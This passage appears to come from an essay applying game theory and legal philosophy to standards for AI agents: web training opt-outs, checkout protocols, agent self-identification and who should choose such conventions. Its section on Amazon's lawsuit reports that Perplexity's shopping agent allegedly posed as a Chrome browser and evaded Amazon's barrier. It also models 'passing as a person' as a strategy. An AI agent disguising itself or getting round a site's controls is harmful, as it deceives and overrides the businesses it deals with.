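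While the group argues, the newspaper goes on earning 6. In the war of attrition described earlier, both sides lose by waiting, but here a search company that already ties the two permissions together loses little, and its *B* may even be above its *C*. It might still want an agreement to avoid lawsuits or regulation. The Decoder reports that a new code of conduct will require Google to let publishers remove their content from AI search features, and Google's *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners* mentions talks with regulators, including the United Kingdom's competition authority. A publisher may get more from such a rule than from the working group.

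The law also makes a favourable definition more valuable. *What the New AI Training Opt-Out Really Means* (Cooper, 2026) explains that most of the largest American and European AI model companies have signed a voluntary code under the European Union's AI Act, in which they promise to follow websites' machine-readable preferences. These companies may therefore have promised to give up a use if it falls under "AI Training".

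Noble (2026), in *The Free and Open Web Is Under Attack at the IETF*, defends automated access to public information on behalf of the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, because crawling helps people find, preserve and analyse what is online. Libraries and universities wanted the vocabulary to list acceptable reasons for ignoring a preference. The December 2025 draft included such a list, with examples from accessibility, teaching and archives. By August 2026 the editors had replaced it with a statement that the vocabulary does not determine whether anyone should follow a preference.

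That omission probably made agreement easier, but a company that trains its models on pages marked "no" still gains data that more scrupulous rivals lack. In this respect the vocabulary is more like the limit on queries in the prisoner's dilemma than the date format, because even a definition everyone agreed on would not be self-enforcing.

### Four companies go ahead

On 30 October 2026 Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic announced support for a shared way for websites to refuse AI training. Kelley, in *Machine-Readable Training Preference Signal*, proposed using the existing syntax of robots.txt. A website names a purpose, AI training, where it would normally name a crawler. It can then refuse training on the whole site except, say, its press releases. Websites previously had to name each company's crawler separately and keep the list up to date.

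Kelley works for Anthropic but submitted the proposal as an individual, so it has no formal standing at the IETF. Cooper notes that anyone can submit such a draft and that more than 1,000 arrive each year. She expects this one could become the standard in practice anyway, because of who supports it. Crawlers already in use could also read it sooner than the working group's own format.

The four companies borrowed the group's definition of training, the part of the vocabulary on which they were closest to agreement, and left out search and AI answers. Google and Microsoft together have almost the entire web search market, as Cooper points out, so they could have made it easy for websites to allow search while refusing training. Their choice is understandable if they would lose more than they gained by separating those permissions. It also resembles Farrell and Saloner's hybrid of committee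 and unilateral commitment. In that model, the committee contains the parties who have to agree, but here the publishers did not take part in announcing the signal.

The companies agreed on the signal but not fully on what it means. *Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic back one AI training opt-out* (Rijo, 2026) compares their announcements.

| Company | Start | Effect on other uses and controls |
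|---|---|---|
| Google | Early 2027 | Also keeps the site out of answers from Gemini, its AI model, that draw on web pages |
| Microsoft | 1 February 2027 | Older opt-out stops working on 1 March 2027 |
| OpenAI | "In the coming months" | Existing crawler controls remain |
| Anthropic | No date, but work has begun | None announced |

A newspaper that wants Gemini to cite its articles but not be trained on them cannot express this with the shared signal. A rival AI company could also ignore the signal. OpenAI's *Making it easier for websites to express AI training preferences* describes the effort as voluntary and encourages other AI companies to join.

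The working group scheduled a session at the IETF's November 2026 meeting in San Francisco. On 6 November Mark Nottingham, one of the group's two chairs, sent members a draft agenda and a poll about another meeting in February 2027, according to the IETF's mailing list archive, so he seems to have expected the work to continue. On 28 November the September version of the vocabulary was still the latest. It carries the same notice as the August version, that its contents do not reflect the group's consensus. The group has therefore missed its second deadline, August 2026, as well as its first. Its participants have mostly agreed on how to write a preference and are close to agreement on training and search, but they remain divided over AI answers.

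### Checkout and payment

The invented travel company and hotel chain now have real counterparts. In September 2025 OpenAI and Stripe, a payments company, published the Agentic Commerce Protocol, which let people buy products inside ChatGPT. Google announced the Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) the same month, and in January 2026 it introduced the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which it had developed with Shopify and several large retailers.

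Google's two protocols, UCP and AP2, work with each other and with A2A because each does a different job. In Jones and Blount's example, once the restaurant manager's agent has chosen a supplier, UCP structures the checkout and AP2 provides proof that someone authorised the purchase. A supplier can announce on its Agent Card that it accepts UCP, and the two agents can then exchange order details in A2A messages.

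Jones and Blount do not include the OpenAI and Stripe protocol among the layers they describe. It competes with UCP at the checkout layer, where both let an agent fill a basket, choose delivery and complete an order with a merchant. It also lets an agent pass on permission to charge a customer, which overlaps with part of what AP2 does, although each could in principle work with the other's checkout.

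The two protocols are fairly mild rivals, because a merchant can accept both. Stripe itself endorsed UCP when Google announced it, and Shopify, which helped design UCP, also worked with OpenAI to bring its merchants into ChatGPT. Suppose each protocol brings a merchant sales worth 5 and costs 1 to support. A merchant that supports both gets 8. If a single shared protocol brought the same total sales, the merchant would get 9, so the split costs it only 1.

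A split between two protocols matters more for small merchants. Suppose reaching all its customers is worth 10 to a small merchant, and supporting a protocol costs 6. With one shared protocol, the merchant would gain 4. With two protocols that each reach half its customers, it would lose 1 on each, so it would support neither. An intermediary such as Shopify or Stripe can avoid this problem by building the connections once for thousands of merchants. It then acts as an adapter and has less reason than its merchants to want a single protocol to win.

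Both protocols leave the merchant as the seller, responsible for the order and for refunds, which settles one of the issues that divided the travel company and the hotel chain. An AI company can still benefit privately from owning the place where people shop, because it can decide which products to show first and may charge merchants for sales. It also benefits if merchants have already prepared their product data for its protocol. A merchant would prefer to keep the shopper on its own site, where it can show other products.

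The dispute over the place of sale may therefore matter more than the dispute over the protocol. In March 2026 OpenAI scaled back buying inside ChatGPT and let merchants use their own checkouts. That was a concession to merchants rather than to Google, and it does not show which protocol will win. If both protocols survive, it may be because intermediaries have made *B* nearly as large as *C*, as the telephone network did for the rival mobile phone systems.

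### Whether a shopping agent must identify itself

Amazon sued Perplexity, an AI search company, in federal court in San Francisco in November 2025. Perplexity's web browser, Comet, includes an agent that can log in to a customer's Amazon account and buy things. Amazon alleges that the agent presented itself as an ordinary Google Chrome browser and that Perplexity evaded a technical barrier Amazon had put up. Perplexity publicly answered that an agent acting on a user's instructions has the same permissions as the user and doesn't need to announce itself separately. Amazon compared Comet to travel agencies and food delivery apps, which in its view operate openly and respect a business's decision not to take part.

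In March 2026 the judge granted a preliminary injunction that barred Comet's agent from the password-protected parts of Amazon's site. She reasoned that Perplexity had the customers' permission but not Amazon's. The appeals court put the injunction on hold later that month. Neither order was a final judgment.

How an agent should identify itself is a fairly easy coordination problem. An A2A Agent Card can already carry a digital signature that lets others check that nobody has altered it. Whether an agent should identify itself at all depends on what the shop will do next. The payoffs below are illustrative, with the agent's developer listed first and the shop second.

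| | Shop admits declared agents | Shop blocks declared agents |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent declares itself** | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |
| **Agent passes as a person** | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

The developer gets only 1 from passing its agent off as a person, because it has to keep avoiding detection and may end up in court. The shop gets 3 from blocking a declared agent, because the customer then visits in person and sees the shop's advertisements. If the agent declares itself, the shop does best to block it. The developer expects this and passes the agent off as a person, so both get 1. This is the only equilibrium in pure strategies, although both would prefer the top left cell, where the agent declares itself and is let in and each gets 2.

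This is not a coordination problem, because the parties do not have two good matches to choose between. The shop would need to make a promise the developer could rely on, for instance in a contract that admits declared agents. But the shop may prefer to go to court. If a judge forbids agents to pass as people, only the top row is left, and the shop can block declared agents and get 3.

If the customer would buy elsewhere, blocking is worth only 1 to the shop, and declaring and admitting becomes an equilibrium. Hiding and blocking is still an equilibrium, so the two sides face something like the stag hunt, in which both prefer the same match but each has to trust the other to aim for it. Many smaller shops are probably in this position. Amazon's customers are less likely to leave, so it is more like the dominant developer that would rather keep its users to itself.

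An adapter does not help when one side wants to refuse the connection. The lawsuit is about a program that lets Comet work with Amazon's site against Amazon's wishes, and Nintendo likewise wanted to stop Atari's adapter.

The AI preferences group has run into the same question of whether a program sent by a person should be treated as that person. Its category for AI use excludes pages that a user directly provides to a model, but the group has not decided whether pasting in a web address counts as providing the page. In April one participant worried that users could get around a site's restrictions this way. A website and an AI company may agree on every label in the vocabulary and still disagree on this question.

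### The four cases compared

| Case | What a shared answer is worth | Who gains from which answer | Would an adapter do? | What happened | Type of problem |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message and tool formats | A great deal, since developers avoid building a connection for every pair | Originators gain some influence and a head start | Often, but less well for long tasks | Rivals adopted MCP, IBM joined A2A, and both protocols moved to one foundation | Close to pure coordination |
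| AI preference vocabulary | One instruction for all companies, and clearer legal duties | Publishers gain from separate permissions, AI companies from narrow restrictions, and search companies from a broad search permission | For the labels, but not for the definitions | The last call failed, the September 2026 draft still lacks consensus, and four companies backed a signal for training only | Pure coordination over labels, distributive conflict over definitions, and a temptation to ignore the result |
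| Checkout and payment | Little for large merchants, more for small ones | Each AI company gains from the protocol that suits its own shopping service | Largely, through intermediaries | Google's protocols complement each other, but UCP competes with the OpenAI and Stripe protocol | Mild distributive conflict |
| Agent identification | A great deal where shops welcome agents, little or nothing to a shop that wants to block them | Shops gain from disclosure, and agents' developers gain from access | No, if the shop refuses access | Amazon won an injunction in March 2026, which the appeals court put on hold | A coordination problem for willing shops, a conflict over access for Amazon |

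## Arguments about who should choose the convention

A court can decide how Perplexity's agent must behave on Amazon's site, but someone would have to set a rule for all developers on what every agent must reveal. A standards body, a legislature or a few large companies could do this. Who should do it depends largely on what the parties stand to gain or lose from the choice of rule.

Suppose developers have to agree on when an agent reveals whom it acts for. A travel company's agent could name the traveller in its first message to a hotel chain's agent, or withhold the name until the two agents have agreed on a price. The hotel chain's agent could demand a name before it quotes a price, or reject any message that names the traveller before they agree on one. If the two companies follow different rules, the booking fails and both get nothing.

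### When almost anyone may choose

If every guest pays the same price and the hotel chain uses the name only to hold the room, each company gets 2 from a booking under either rule.

In this version, almost anyone who can make a choice known to both companies may choose. Both companies gain from having a rule, and neither would be better off under the other rule, so neither has grounds to complain about the choice. A standards body, a civil servant or the hotel chain itself could make it. Consulting everyone beforehand would take time and could not produce a better result.

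The legal philosopher John Finnis argues in *The Authority of Law in the Predicament of Contemporary Social Theory* (1985) that a group can coordinate its actions only through unanimity or authority. Two companies can exchange promises, but thousands of developers will rarely all agree, so somebody may have to choose for them. His two options seem to leave out conventions that nobody selects, such as the words that groups of language models converge on by interacting repeatedly in pairs. Still, authority is usually quicker when the parties are many and scattered.

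In pure coordination, the authority that chooses the convention can be very weak. It has to tell the players its choice but doesn't have to enforce it, because players who know the solution have no reason to depart from it. Finnis thinks this makes pure coordination a poor model of law, because real people often do have reasons to break a law.

He was replying to Joseph Raz, who argued in *The Authority of Law* (1979) that people have no general moral obligation to obey the law, even in a good society. Raz accepted that law helps people cooperate by making public a scheme and each person's part in it. But he thought their moral reason to take part came from the cooperation itself. If enough people are keeping a river clean, each person has a reason to do the same, whether the practice began by law, through a campaign by enthusiasts, or spontaneously.

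Finnis imagines a farmer on the riverbank who thinks the clean-river policy is a mistake. He argues that a campaign would not give the farmer sufficient reason to comply but a law would, because the same legal system protects his farm and enforces his sales contracts, and fairness requires him to accept its burdens along with its benefits.

Raz's argument fits the disclosure rule when each company gets 2 either way. A developer should then follow whatever rule the others follow, regardless of where it came from. Finnis's argument is relevant when a developer would prefer a different rule, or none.

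Even in pure coordination, only one party can choose the convention. If a standards body announces one rule and the hotel chain announces the other, the companies still don't know which to follow. The chooser's authority is also limited to the question it is settling. Viehoff, in *Democratic Equality and Political Authority*, observes that a state may have authority based on coordination, consent or expertise over some issues without having it over everything. Similarly, a body that may decide when agents exchange names has no automatic right to decide what hotels do with those names.

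Sometimes nobody needs to choose a convention. If the agents could ask each other at the start of each booking which order to use, and asking reduced each company's payoff by 0.1, both companies would get 1.9 without a shared rule.

### When the choice divides the gains

Now suppose the hotel chain charges some guests more than others. If it learns a guest's name before quoting a price, it can recognise guests who rarely look elsewhere, so it gets 3 and the travel company gets 2. If the name comes after the price, the travel company gets 3 and the hotel chain gets 2. Both companies still want a shared rule, but whoever chooses it also decides who gets the extra 1 on every booking. Schotter (2023) notes in *On the Evolution of Coordination and Inequality-Preserving Conventions* that the way people coordinate often affects how the gains are divided. A company that always gets the smaller share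 can reasonably ask why the chooser had the right to decide.

The legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron sees much of politics this way. In *Law and Disagreement* (1999), he describes the "circumstances of politics", in which people feel the need for a common decision but disagree about what it should be. According to adambrown.info's *Waldron law and disagreement*, a set of reading notes, he compares law to the battle of the sexes and suggests that a legal system can help by attaching sanctions to one of the options.

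In the disclosure game, a regulator could fine any company that uses the name-later rule. A fine of more than 2 per booking would make the hotel chain ask for the name first whatever the travel company did, and the travel company would have to follow. This would end the uncertainty, but the regulator would still need a fair way to decide which rule to penalise.

Waldron favours majority decision, which he calls "a respectful procedure" as well as a useful technical device (quoted in Eisgruber 2002, *Democracy and Disagreement*). He rejects choosing the procedure most likely to reach the right answer. Latham-Gambi (2020), in *Jeremy Waldron and the Circumstances of Politics*, explains that Waldron considers this question-begging, because people need a procedure precisely when they disagree about the right answer. For example, if developers let a privacy regulator choose the disclosure rule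 because it would be sure to protect travellers' names, they would already have decided what the rule should do.

Estlund (2000), in *Jeremy Waldron on Law and Disagreement*, objects that fairness alone cannot justify majority rule, because tossing a coin is just as fair. Waldron replies that voting gives each person a better chance of determining the result than a lottery that selects one person's view. Suppose three developers are each equally likely to favour either rule. One developer's vote is decisive if the other two disagree, which happens half the time, but a lottery would select that developer's view only a third of the time. With 101 developers, the chances are about 8% with voting and 1% with a lottery.

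Estlund accepts the mathematics but doubts that the chance of being decisive matters so much. If it did, he says, we should prefer very small assemblies. A better reason to vote on the disclosure rule is that the discussion beforehand might reveal that one rule is better for everyone. If the companies already know that the payoffs are 3 and 2 under one rule and 2 and 3 under the other, they know that neither rule is better for everyone, and flipping a coin is quicker than voting.

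It also matters whether the parties have different opinions or just different interests. Latham-Gambi points out that two people who each want the last biscuit do not necessarily disagree about anything, though they would if each believed they had a right to it. Waldron's argument from respect is about disagreements. If the hotel chain wants names only so that it can charge more, it has no view about justice for the others to respect, although it may still deserve a fair share of the gains. The argument has more force if the chain also believes people should know whom they are dealing with.

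Voting works less well among companies than among citizens. In *Five to Four*, Waldron (2014) lists three usual defences of majority decision: it is efficient, it finds the best answer, and it respects political equality. He doubts that they apply as easily to courts. The third applies poorly to a standards body, because companies don't have citizens' claim to equality, and a company could gain votes by splitting into subsidiaries. If five of a body's seven members own hotels, they can also outvote the other two whenever the two groups' interests conflict.

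Even fair votes on a set of related questions can leave most voters outvoted on most of them, a result Finnis cites from the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe. Suppose five developers vote separately on whether agents must reveal a traveller's name, home country and employer. Two vote yes to all three proposals, and the other three each vote yes to only one, each choosing a different one. Every proposal passes by three votes to two, but three of the five developers are outvoted on two of the three proposals.

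The parties may also disagree about the procedure for choosing a convention. Estlund argues that this is a problem for Waldron, who seems to believe that authority needs a justification nobody can reasonably reject, that people can reasonably reject any view of fairness, and that majority decisions have authority. The first two beliefs rule out the third. Estlund suggests that Waldron should accept that nobody can reasonably reject certain views about fair procedure.

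Developers may manage with less. Choosing between a vote and an arbitrator is also a coordination problem with some distributive conflict, but the conflict is milder than the one over the convention if the procedure will cover many later decisions and nobody knows yet who will win them. Developers therefore have a reason to agree on a procedure before anyone proposes a rule on names.

A procedure won't end every argument. Latham-Gambi observes that people often disagree about what a law requires, and argues that they should respect it anyway to affirm their commitment to a political community. Developers in different countries don't form such a community. If a rule requires an agent to name "the person it acts for", and two developers disagree about whether this means the traveller or the employer who is paying, the rule has not produced the coordination they wanted.

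### How conventions come to favour one group

Developers might try to avoid deciding who chooses the convention by letting one emerge from practice. The philosopher Cailin O'Connor gives a reason to be wary of this in *The Origins of Unfairness* (2019). In a 2021 UCI interview of the same title, she says that unfair conventions easily emerge in her models even when nobody is biased, as long as the population has distinct groups and everyone learns to do what benefits them.

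O'Connor (2022), in *Why Natural Social Contracts are Not Fair*, explains how this happens. Two people divide something worth 10, and each asks for 3, 5 or 7. Each gets what they asked for if the demands total 10 or less, and nothing otherwise. Over time, people repeat or copy the demands that work.

In a population without groups, people most often end up asking for 5. Some populations instead end up with a mixture of people who ask for 3 and people who ask for 7. Those who ask for 3 always get it, and in a stable mixture those who ask for 7 also average 3, which is less than the 5 each person gets when everyone asks for 5.

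If the population has two groups that can recognise each other, one group can always ask for 7 when the two meet, while the other asks for 3. Nothing goes to waste, and nobody in the disadvantaged group can do better by asking for 5, because they would then get nothing. The groups can be identical in every other way. In an early model by Axtell, Epstein and Young, two groups most often reached an equal division but also regularly reached unequal ones.

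Buyers' agents and sellers' agents can recognise each other in the same way. Suppose most hotels' agents refuse to quote a price without a name. A travel company that withholds names loses bookings, so it learns to give them, which makes it safer for the next hotel to demand them. The resulting rule can favour sellers even though nobody decided that it should.

O'Connor describes two advantages that can help one group get more than another. The first is losing less when bargaining fails. A group in this position is slower to learn to ask for little, so it tends to end up with more. Its gains may then improve its fallback and help it in the next bargain too. The second advantage is size. If large developers run 90 of 100 agents and the agents meet at random, a small developer's agent deals with a large developer's agent about nine times in ten, while a large developer's agent deals with a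 small developer's agent only about once in ten. The small developers therefore learn faster how to deal with the large ones, and they often learn to make safe, modest demands. In some games, however, the faster learners gain.

Unequal gains may be fair if one side did more of the work. If the hotel chain had paid for a system that checks travellers' names for everyone, for example, it might deserve the extra 1. *Inequality and Inequity in the Emergence of Conventions* (Cochran and O'Connor, 2019) studies a game in which two people first decide how hard to work and then divide what they produce. Only three of the game's nine stable outcomes are equitable, and in most of the paper's models groups were much more likely to reach an inequitable one.

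The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* review of O'Connor's *The Origins of Unfairness* describes her models as showing how unfairness could have arisen. They don't establish how often it did arise this way. Developers can also negotiate and plan ahead, unlike the people in the models, who repeat what has worked. The models are therefore more useful for showing that a convention can be unfair even if nobody imposed it than for predicting which rule agents will adopt.

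### Calling a choice technical

A company that gains from a rule has a reason to call the choice technical, because others may then let its engineers decide. The hotel chain could say that asking for the name first is tidier because its booking records begin with a name. If everyone believed this and so accepted that almost anyone may choose the rule, the chain could choose it and gain an extra 1 on every booking.

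The travel company can reply by offering to make the choice itself, which the chain should accept if it has nothing to gain. A refusal wouldn't prove that the chain has a hidden gain, because it may sincerely believe that asking first prevents fraud. Agreement wouldn't prove that the choice is harmless either, since the chain might charge everyone the same today but start setting prices by customer next year, when the rule is already in place.

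Who should choose also depends on which part of the convention is being decided. Almost anyone may decide how to write the name in a message, but fewer people may decide when the agent has to provide it. The AI preferences working group similarly agreed on its labels while still disputing its definitions.

Companies can also exaggerate a conflict. A developer that doesn't care when agents exchange names might pretend to care so that the others will compensate it. Offering to let that developer choose the rule for everyone tests for this too. If it declines, it probably wanted the compensation more than the rule.

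### The cost of delay

Treating every format as a political question would also harm people. Some bookings fail while developers consult, and a fair procedure does not help a traveller whose flight has just been cancelled. Binmore (2007), in *The Origins of Fair Play*, mentions everyday problems such as who gives way in heavy traffic and whose turn it is to wash the dishes. Society would break down if each led to a conflict, but people mostly solve them through shared ideas of fairness, without noticing.

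Suppose the payoffs in the disclosure game are monthly, and a full consultation takes nine months longer than a quick decision in the hotel chain's favour. The travel company loses 2 a month while it waits, or 18 in total. If it is certain to win the consultation, it then gets 3 a month instead of 2 and needs another 18 months to make up the loss. If it has an even chance of winning, its expected gain takes 36 months to cover the loss. If both rules are worth 2 to it, it never makes up the loss.

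So a long consultation makes sense only when the private benefit is large and the rule will last. In smaller disputes, the companies can toss a coin, which is fair and quick. Finnis considers "speed with clarity" one of the advantages of law, and a regulator with the power to decide may be faster than a committee that needs everyone to agree.

The companies could also adopt a provisional rule at once and hold the consultation afterwards, but the provisional rule might become permanent. O'Connor stresses that a significant number of people have to act differently before an unfair convention shifts. The provisional rule should therefore have an end date on which the other rule replaces it, unless both companies agree otherwise. The companies should also avoid building systems that work with only one of the rules.

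### People who have no vote

So far, only the companies' payoffs have counted. Now suppose some travellers will pay more if the hotel chain knows who they are, and the chain shares the extra income with the travel company.

| Rule | Travel company | Hotel chain | Travellers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name first | 3 | 3 | −3 | 3 |
| Name later | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |

The companies have no conflict, and both would vote for the name-first rule. But that rule leaves travellers 3 worse off and makes the total lower than it would be under the other rule. Anyone who looked only at the developers' preferences would miss this and call the choice easy.

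Developers might answer that competition protects travellers, because a company that treats them badly will lose them to a rival. That protection depends on rivals following different rules. If every developer follows the same convention, a traveller who wants to remain unnamed until the end cannot switch to a company that allows it, and developers may lose an incentive to treat travellers well.

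O'Connor's models suggest another problem with the name-first rule. Unfair conventions in the models depend on people being able to tell which group others belong to. She cites Popa and colleagues, who found that unfairness was less likely to evolve when group membership was more ambiguous. A name can reveal a traveller's sex or suggest their ethnic background, so a hotel's agent that receives the name before quoting a price could learn to charge groups differently. It could not do this if the name came after the price. The name-first rule might also increase bookings, but according to the review of her book, O'Connor warns that encouraging more dealings between groups also means more discrimination if the existing terms are unfair.

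Other people may need agents to reveal more. The owner of a small guesthouse who gets forty enquiries an hour has good reason to ask whether they come from forty families or from one competitor studying her prices. Outsiders' interests therefore conflict, and one consumer representative on a committee can't speak for all of them.

A legislature is better placed to weigh these interests, because travellers and guesthouse owners can vote. Lawmakers could decide when a business may demand a name and leave the message format to a standards body. But bookings often cross borders, so developers may still have to choose between different countries' rules.

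### A developer that would rather have no rule

Some developers may believe that one of the rules is morally wrong. Suppose a charity's agent books rooms for people escaping violent partners. The charity is willing to give a client's name to the hotel where she will stay, but not to every hotel it asks for a price.

| | Hotel chain: name first | Hotel chain: name later |
|---|---|---|
| **Charity: name first** | −5, 3 | −5, 0 |
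| **Charity: name later** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

The charity would rather have no booking than follow the other rule, so it will withhold the name whatever the hotel chain does. The hotel chain does best to accept this, and the charity gets the rule it wants. Because this is the only equilibrium, there is no coordination problem and nothing for a third party to choose.

Other developers therefore have a reason to invent moral objections. But refusing is less effective when the hotel chain needs one rule for many developers. Suppose it deals with *n* developers, including the charity, and all the others will accept either rule. The name-first rule earns the chain 3(*n* − 1), because the charity drops out, and the name-later rule earns it 2*n*. With more than three developers, the chain earns more from the name-first rule, and the charity's clients have to find rooms elsewhere. A majority vote could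 easily have the same result.

Finnis noticed a similar difficulty in the river example, where many people would prefer no scheme to any of the likely ones. He answered by considering the whole legal system, in which people who bear a burden in one area benefit in others. A standards body could make a modest version of this argument to the travel company, which might lose on names but gain on refunds. But Finnis thought only a legal order could promise such a fair balance.

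The argument is weaker against the charity. Finnis's farmer thinks the law is unwise and will cost him money, whereas the charity thinks that following the rule could get someone killed. A better rule on refunds does not make up for that.

The charity might benefit more from an exception to the convention than from a change in who chooses it. A trusted intermediary could confirm to hotels that a client is real and will pay, and pass on the name only once the booking is certain. If this worked almost as well for the hotel chain as knowing the name, there would be little reason to insist on one rule for everyone. Somebody would still have to decide who qualifies, because developers with less pressing reasons to hide their clients would apply too. Neither the hotel chain nor the charity would trust the other to decide.
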